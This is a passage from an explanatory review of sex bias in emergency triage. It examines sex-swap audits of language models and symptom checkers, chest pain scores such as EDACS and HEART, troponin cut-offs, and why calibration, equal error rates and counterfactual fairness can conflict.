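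Gemini's answers fit this fairly well. It diagnosed IIH in all the women aged 25 or 38, but in only 77% of the men aged 25 and 27% of the men aged 38. It never diagnosed IIH in patients aged 65, an age at which the condition is rare.

The other two models fit the explanation less well. GPT-5.4-mini diagnosed IIH in 67% of the young women and 53% of the young men, but that 13-point gap can hardly account for a 60-point gap in emergency referrals. It mentioned a tumour or other mass in a third of its answers to young men and in none to young women, which may matter more. Claude mentioned IIH for every 25-year-old of either sex, but for the men it nearly always listed a possible mass as well. At 38 it still diagnosed IIH in 87% of women and sent all of them to an emergency department, so a diagnosis of IIH evidently does not force a low urgency rating. Wong could have tested the explanation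 directly by sometimes asking only for the urgency, without a diagnosis.

### Whether the base rate justifies the difference

The models correctly rate IIH as more likely in a young woman than in a young man, which makes a tumour a less likely cause of her symptoms. Suppose that in one city over a year, brain tumours cause these symptoms in 10 young men and 10 young women, and IIH causes them in 10 young men and 70 young women. If nothing else caused them, a young man with the symptoms would have a 50% chance of having a tumour and a young woman a 12.5% chance.

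A lower chance of a brain tumour justifies less urgency only if it is low enough for the patient to wait safely, and one in eight is far too high. The other seven women are also at risk, because untreated IIH can permanently damage their sight. The symptoms can also come from a clot in the veins that drain the brain, which is more common in young women than in young men. In the Dutch records, women with headaches had a higher death rate than men with headaches. The base rate is a good reason to name a different diagnosis as most likely for a woman, but it doesn't give good grounds for sending her home to book an appointment.

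The models described many of the appointments they recommended to women with words such as "urgent evaluation", and a prompt eye examination may be a reasonable first step after two weeks of symptoms. Wong didn't ask any clinicians what they would have advised. In one part of the paper he treats emergency referral as correct for everybody, but in another he accepts that the study cannot show whether the women's rate or the men's was closer to correct.

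The test also uses only one message, and repeating it thirty times shows how consistent a model's answers are but adds no information about other symptoms or wording. The test did not allow follow-up questions about the patient's weight or medication, either of which might have been more informative than her sex. All three models are cheaper versions that developers are likely to build into health apps, and their makers' strongest models might answer differently.

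### Sex and race together

In some audits, models instead rate women as more urgent than men. Lee and colleagues took a small public sample of the Boston records and gave each patient 12 identities, combining two sexes with six racial groups. Seven models triaged the resulting 2,280 versions. Sex had no significant overall effect in four models (Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3-mini). The other three gave women more urgent levels. Claude 3 Sonnet's average level was 2.68 for women and 2.95 for men.

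The largest differences were between groups defined by both sex and race. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05. The paper describes white men as the least prioritised group across all the models, but in its own averages they came last, or tied for last, in only three of the seven. Gemini rated them as more urgent than the average man.

Lee and colleagues suggest that developers trying to make models safer may have overcorrected in favour of some groups, but they had no way to test this. With so few patients, a handful of borderline cases could also account for much of a difference between two groups.

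Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of identities. They had a language model write 500 emergency cases, added one of 23 identity labels or none, and asked nine models four questions about each version. The triage question, which allowed only "urgent" or "non-urgent" as an answer, showed the fewest differences of the four. With the models combined, Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients were more likely to be rated urgent than patients with no label, but by less than 2 percentage points.

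The gaps were much larger in recommendations for mental health assessments. GPT-4o recommended one 73% more often for homeless patients than for patients with no label. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the final version in 2025 covered 1,000 cases, 32 labels and more than 1.7 million answers, and showed the same broad pattern. Because the audit compared each label with no label, it is more informative about the labelled groups than about the effect of changing only "woman" to "man".

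Newer models have not always done better. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 of these emergency cases in *New Model, Old Risks* and found no improvement on GPT-4o. Nobody appears to have published a sex-swap test of triage for the models released in autumn 2026. Results have differed too much between models for the older tests to show how these would perform.

### Chatbots and symptom checkers for the public

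OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's sex and race, any obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends played the symptoms down. Sex and race had no significant effect on the chatbot's advice.

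This is the main null result for a product that patients use directly, but it is weak. For race, the data are consistent with anything from 8 points less undertriage of Black patients to 14 points more, and the researchers describe the results for sex as similar. A test of this size could easily miss a gap as large as DeepSeek's. The researchers nevertheless write that the chatbot resists the biases found in general-purpose models, a claim their intervals are too wide to support.

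The chatbot wrongly advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 answers about two emergencies, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Its advice on borderline cases changed in 13% of answers when family or friends made light of the symptoms, compared with 3% when they did not. If relatives play down women's symptoms more than men's, a chatbot that ignores the patient's sex could still give women worse advice.

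In *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026) entered four sets of symptoms into three consumer services, once for "John" and once for "Jane", both in their forties. For chest pressure spreading down the left arm, Isabel Healthcare listed a heart attack first for John and third for Jane, and it reversed those rankings for jaw ache, back pain and fatigue without chest pain. Ada Health gave John the higher chance of a heart attack in both cases, but its advice for that diagnosis was to seek emergency care for both patients.

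Docus AI gave contradictory explanations when the symptoms did not include chest pain. It rated John's chance of an acute coronary syndrome as high, explaining that the syndrome can cause "atypical" symptoms "especially in males". It rated Jane's chance as moderate, explaining that the syndrome can present atypically "especially in women". It called immediate medical attention crucial for John and prompt evaluation important for Jane.

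Khan and Paasche-Orlow ran each case only once and always entered John first, so some of these differences may be the kind of noise that made DeepSeek give different answers to identical text. Even so, Docus explained a high estimate for John and a lower one for the female patient with the same word, so that word cannot have been the reason for either estimate.

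## What the clinical evidence changes in the reading of an audit

An audit that changes "John" to "Jane" shows whether a program responds to a patient's name and stated sex. But sex can also affect a triage level through the words in the notes, cut-offs that fit one sex less well, and real differences in how ill women and men are. To interpret an audit, a reader has to know which of these effects it could have detected.

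### Four routes to a different triage level

A patient's sex affects triage most directly when a nurse or a program responds to the fact that she is a woman. In the French chest pain experiment, the symptoms were identical, so the 13-point gap in emergency ratings came from how the patients looked.

The wording of the record can have the same effect. If a nurse writes that a woman is anxious but doesn't record that her arm feels heavy, anyone who relies on the note will underestimate her risk, even if they never learn her sex.

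A cut-off can also fit one sex less well than the other. Under Abbott's single troponin limit of 26 ng/L, a reading of 20 counted as normal for everyone, although very few healthy women have a reading that high.

Women and men with the same complaint may differ in how likely they are to be seriously ill. In Western Australia, men with chest pain were about twice as likely as similar women to die or be diagnosed with an acute coronary syndrome within 30 days. Triage levels that reflect this will differ between women and men even if nobody misjudges a patient.

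| Design | Marker | Wording of the record | Ill-fitting cut-off | Real difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing recorded triage levels | Mixed with the rest | Mixed with the rest | Mixed with the rest | Mixed with the rest |
| Showing one written case as a woman or a man | Yes | No | No | Only if participants allow for it |
| Sex-swap audit | Yes | No | No | Only if the model uses sex as a sign of risk |
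| Comparing notes with recordings of the conversation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Measuring error rates at a cut-off, by sex | No | No | Yes | No |
| Comparing outcomes at the same triage level | Mixed with the rest | Mixed with the rest | Mixed with the rest | Mixed with the rest |
| Comparing outcomes for the same complaint and readings | No | No | No | Yes, if later care was equal |

A sex-swap audit changes the patient's recorded sex and leaves the note and every reading the same. A symptom left out of the note, such as a heavy arm, is missing from both versions of the record, and both have the same troponin result, so neither the missing symptom nor the troponin result can make the predictions differ. If the predictions do differ, the audit can't show whether the difference reflects real risk or a stereotype.

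*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) points out that every earlier audit of pain treatment stated the patient's race and sex explicitly. In one of them, neither affected the pain ratings or opioid recommendations that GPT-4 and Gemini gave for 40 real cases. The paper also describes an audit, judged against patients' outcomes, in which race, language and insurance did not lead to harmful changes in priority, but a psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use did. A model can therefore be unaffected by the labels auditors usually change and still respond badly to other details in the record.

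### A rule that passes and a score that fails

Suppose triage software moves every adult with a systolic blood pressure below 100 up to level 2. An auditor tests it on 1,000 women and 1,000 men in their twenties, all well enough to go home, and then swaps the sex in every record. The swap doesn't change anyone's blood pressure, so no level changes and the flip rate is zero. But at the rates Wong and colleagues found in Oxford, the software moves about 97 of the women and 23 of the men up to level 2.

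Nearly all of these are false alarms. Hospitals use the same cut-off to help identify sepsis, and Wong and colleagues cite evidence that men are more prone to sepsis than women. The rule therefore produces more alarms for women, who are at lower risk, and the audit does not detect this.

Correcting the rule would make the software fail the audit. If the hospital lowered the limit for young women to 95, a woman with a reading of 98 would stay at level 3, while the male copy of her record would move to level 2. The audit would report this difference as a skew against women.

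Troponin limits could mislead an auditor in the other direction. A chest pain program that used the single limit would treat a reading of 20 as normal for both a woman and her male copy, so it would pass the audit despite missing heart injury in women. If it were corrected to use separate limits of 16 for women and 34 for men, it would flag only the woman and fail the audit for a skew against men.

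A score can also fail an audit because it accounts for a real difference in risk. The International Early Warning Score gives men extra points, so swapping the recorded sex changes every patient's total and the urgency assigned to anyone close to a threshold. But Candel and colleagues calculate that, if staff acted on a 5% risk of death, this score would identify 15% more of the patients who die than NEWS would, without more false alarms. Most of the gain probably comes from including age, though adding sex made the predicted risks more accurate.

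The result of a sex-swap audit therefore doesn't establish whether software is fair or biased. Someone still has to check whether the patients' conditions justified treating them alike or differently.

### Six points for being a man

The Emergency Department Assessment of Chest Pain Score (EDACS) openly counts being male as a risk. Doctors use it after triage to decide which patients with chest pain can go home early. RCEMLearning's *EDACS-ADP Pathway*, from the teaching site of Britain's Royal College of Emergency Medicine, lists the points:

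| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 18–45 | 2 |
| Age 46–50 | 4, then 2 more for each further five years, up to 20 |
| Male sex | 6 |
| Age 18–50 with known coronary disease or three risk factors | 4 |
| Sweating with the pain | 3 |
| Pain that spreads to the arm or shoulder | 5 |
| Pain that starts or worsens on breathing in | −4 |
| Pain that returns when someone presses on the chest | −6 |

(RCEMLearning prints the last two without their minus signs. FPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, has them as deductions, which makes sense because such pain is less likely to come from the heart.)

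A patient is low risk if the total is below 16, the electrocardiogram shows no new signs of poor blood supply, and troponin is normal on arrival and two hours later. A 58-year-old woman whose pain spreads to her arm scores 13, so she can go home if her tests are normal. A man of the same age with the same pain scores 19, because being male adds as many points as being 15 years older, and he stays for observation and another troponin test.

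*Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* (Ashburn, O'Neill and colleagues, 2021) describes how Than and others derived the score and these points from 37 candidate variables in a study of 1,974 patients in New Zealand. Combined with the electrocardiogram and troponin tests, the score identified at least 99% of the patients who died, had a heart attack or needed an unplanned procedure within 30 days. Across nine studies with 11,578 patients, the figure was 96%, and in a small American study it was 88%. These overall figures can't show whether six points is the right adjustment for sex.

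One recent study raises doubts about EDACS, a risk score for chest pain. *Impact of educational level on EDACS performance for chest pain risk stratification* (Karaali and Yurtsever, 2026) applied the score to 177 patients at a Turkish hospital. On points alone, 100 were low risk, but the electrocardiogram or troponin result moved 48 of them out of that group. Women's adjusted odds of being moved were 2.75 times men's (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 5.86).

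This could mean that the points underestimate women's risk, but part of the result may come from how the score is calculated. Because women don't get the six points, more of them start in the low-risk group, and only patients in that group can move up. If the comparison also included patients who already scored 16 or more, women would have higher odds of moving even if the score suited both sexes equally well. The patients were also unusual because about half already had coronary disease. The full pathway did catch these women because it requires both tests, so using the points alone at a triage desk would be riskier.

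Doctors can also assess chest pain without taking the patient's sex into account. The HEART Pathway uses the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, so it would pass a sex-swap audit that EDACS would fail. Ashburn and colleagues report that it was equally safe for women and men, although it classed more women as low risk. In a study of 4,399 American patients, 0.4% of those the HEART Pathway classed as low risk had a serious cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 1.0% for EDACS. But the HEART Pathway classed only 38% of patients as low risk, compared with 58% for EDACS, so its greater safety meant keeping more people in hospital.

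Leaving sex out may put men at a disadvantage in other scores. According to the review *Sex as a Biological Variable in Emergency Medicine Research and Clinical Practice*, men rated low risk by the original HEART score or the older TIMI score had worse outcomes than women with the same rating, so early discharge may be less safe for these men. A sex-swap audit would not detect this difference, because neither score includes sex.

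### Pregnant patients

The adult norms fit pregnant women worst, and sex-swap audits leave these women out. Young and Matthews excluded obstetric cases, and the Bordeaux team removed any record with words related to pregnancy. Software that relied on NEWS would give a low-risk rating to the woman described earlier, who was 34 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and a raised temperature. Neither audit could have revealed this mistake.

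Auditors could vary whether the patient is pregnant instead of varying the patient's sex. They could give the software the same readings for a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant and for one who is not pregnant, and check whether the triage level changes when it should. They could do the same for a woman who gave birth a week ago.

### Whether sex can change while all else stays the same

These audits are based on counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues defined in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). Under this definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. This assumes that it makes sense to change someone's sex and leave the rest of the person as it was.

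Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex often cannot be separated from the other variables in an analysis. They discuss a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. The gap disappeared within individual departments, because women had applied more often to departments that were harder to enter. The usual causal analysis treats sex and choice of department as separate, so a researcher can hold the department fixed, change the sex, and call any remaining difference the direct effect of sex.

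That step relies on modularity, the assumption that one causal link can change while the others stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that many supposed effects of sex are part of what being a woman or a man means in a society. They compare this to Catholicism, where belief in the Pope's authority is part of what makes the religion what it is rather than a separate effect of being Catholic. If all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass for a Saturday service at a synagogue, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing.

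They also argue that discrimination by sex is a special kind of wrong because sex has social meaning. Rejecting applicants with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but earlobes have no such meaning, whereas people treat women and men differently in many areas of life. An analysis that isolates sex by removing these social differences also removes, in their view, what made the treatment discriminatory.

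If a triage note records that a woman with abdominal pain is crying, changing "she" to "he" leaves the crying in place, but a nurse who rarely sees men cry may take it as a sign of worse pain. It's hard to say whether the nurse is responding to the patient's sex or to what crying usually means in a man. Blood tests raise the same problem, since a troponin reading of 20 is abnormal for a woman and normal for a man. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) goes further, concluding that counterfactual methods may need an incoherent theory of what categories like race are.

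The best reply is to make a narrower claim about what the test shows. Guerra-Adames and colleagues state that their audit measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to markers of sex in a record, not how nurses behave. An auditor can edit a record and count the predictions that change without a theory of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that someone could describe a candidate as a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility and watch how a decision-maker reacts, and they dispute only what the reaction shows.

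This reply is convincing, but it limits what the result can mean. The edited record no longer describes the same patient as she would have been if she were a man. The number of changed predictions is therefore not the number of women who would have had a more urgent level as men, although a reader would naturally understand the French team's national projection that way.

### Why three tests of fairness can conflict

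Triage software often can't meet all three conditions a hospital might want: a given triage level means the same risk for women and men (calibration), the software misses the same share of seriously ill women and men (equal error rates), and a record gets the same level when only the patient's sex is changed.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have chest pain, and the software puts 400 of the men and 200 of the women in level 2:

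| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks among patients in level 2 | 80 of 400 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Heart attacks among patients in level 3 | 12 of 600 (2%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Heart attack patients wrongly placed in level 3 | 12 of 92 (13%) | 16 of 56 (29%) |
| Other patients placed in level 2 | 320 of 908 (35%) | 160 of 944 (17%) |

The software is perfectly calibrated, but it misses 29% of the women's heart attacks and 13% of the men's. To miss about the same share in women as in men, it would have to move nine more women with heart attacks into level 2. If it can't distinguish them from the other women in level 3, it would have to move about 450 women to include those nine. Level 2 would then hold 650 women, of whom 49 (7.5%) were having a heart attack, compared with 20% of the men in that level, so the software would no longer be calibrated.

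Young and Matthews cite a proof by Alexandra Chouldechova that this conflict is unavoidable when the outcome is more common in one group, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. Choosing between the criteria is therefore a value judgment. A woman having a heart attack has good reason to care most about the share of such women the software misses. A hospital must also consider the patients who would wait longer if 450 more women moved ahead of them.

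Treating swapped records alike can conflict with calibration too, because a single estimate can't be right for women and men whose risks differ.

Young and Matthews call DeepSeek's results a "Chouldechova-style dissociation" because the model was well calibrated by sex but favoured the male version of a record by more than two to one. The comparison is loose, since Chouldechova's proof concerns error rates, not sex-swapped pairs. The proof doesn't show that DeepSeek had to treat the male and female versions differently to be calibrated.

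### When a model should treat women and men differently

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating groups alike. They argue that a model should also recognise differences that matter, and give the example of Claude wrongly answering that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

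The benchmark has 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Half require the model to distinguish between two groups, and half require it to treat them the same. Difference awareness is the share of real differences that the model identifies correctly. Contextual awareness falls when the model also reports differences that don't exist.

An auditor could adapt both measures to triage. The test set could contain 100 cases in which the patient's sex should change the triage level and 100 in which it should not. If a model correctly changes the level in 60 of the first group and wrongly changes it in 20 of the second, its difference awareness is 60%, and its contextual awareness is 60 out of 80, or 75%. A model that ignored sex would score zero on both flip rate and difference awareness.

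Two of the ten models Wang and colleagues tested, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Telling models to be unbiased nearly always made them worse at recognising real differences. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but chose neither sex after being told to be unbiased. More capable models were better at avoiding invented differences, but no better at recognising real ones.

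The researchers ran these tests in late 2024, so the results may not hold for current models. Because they also left out medical reasons for treating groups differently, readers cannot infer from the scores how a model would handle pregnancy or troponin.

Wang and colleagues also separate questions of fact from questions of value, and triage audits would be clearer if they did the same. Whether healthy women have lower troponin than healthy men is a question of fact, but better data alone won't settle whether men's higher death rate should give them an earlier place in the queue, because that is partly a question of value.

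Other researchers avoid the problem by choosing cases in which sex should make no difference. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) uses cases written from textbooks and guidelines, in which the same findings should lead to the same initial diagnoses in women and men. If a model changes its list of diagnoses when the stated sex changes, the failure is easier to interpret, because a real difference in risk is unlikely to explain it. The study also tested whether models would guess the sex of patients whose descriptions didn't mention it. Cases chosen this way can't show how a model handles chest pain or other complaints for which sex does affect the risk.

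### An audit that would cover all four routes

A fuller audit would have one group of experienced nurses triage the original notes with all signs of the patient's sex removed, and another group triage the same notes with the sex visible. Neither group would meet the patients, so any systematic difference between the groups would come from seeing the patient's sex. Researchers could then compare both sets of triage levels with those the hospital's nurses assigned.

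Guerra-Adames and colleagues acknowledge that checking the rewritten text is no substitute for having clinicians triage the cases again. Their audit could still help choose which notes the clinicians review, since most of the net difference in Bordeaux was between triage levels 2 and 3. Pregnant patients would need a separate review by nurses who knew about the pregnancy.

Reviewers who read only the triage notes can't tell which symptoms nurses left out. With patients' consent, researchers could record some triage conversations and count how many of the symptoms each patient mentioned reached the record. If nurses omitted arm pain for 20% of the women who mentioned it and 10% of the men, that would be direct evidence that they write up women's and men's symptoms differently. A research nurse could also interview patients separately before diagnosis, as Ferry and colleagues arranged in Edinburgh.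 That would be less intrusive, but patients may describe their symptoms differently the second time.

For each cut-off, the audit would need the share of well patients flagged and the share of seriously ill patients missed, separately for women and men. The Oxford study provides only the first. Wong and colleagues point out that deaths are rare among younger adults, which makes separate limits for them hard to test. Researchers could count intensive care admissions or confirmed severe infections as well as deaths. Emond and colleagues also call for checking any adapted vital-sign limits against patients' outcomes.

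The last part would link triage records to later diagnoses and deaths, including those at other hospitals. Stewart and colleagues did this in Western Australia, but with too few seriously ill patients to determine whether nurses gave women less urgent triage levels. If the true shares in levels 3 and 4 were the 3.6% and 2.3% they observed, a study would need about 2,600 patients of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a study should also use separate troponin limits for women and men, or it will miss some women with heart injury.

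These parts are most useful when they cover the same patients. For the woman whose note left out that her arm felt heavy, a recording would show that symptom, and the linked records might show that she was having a heart attack.
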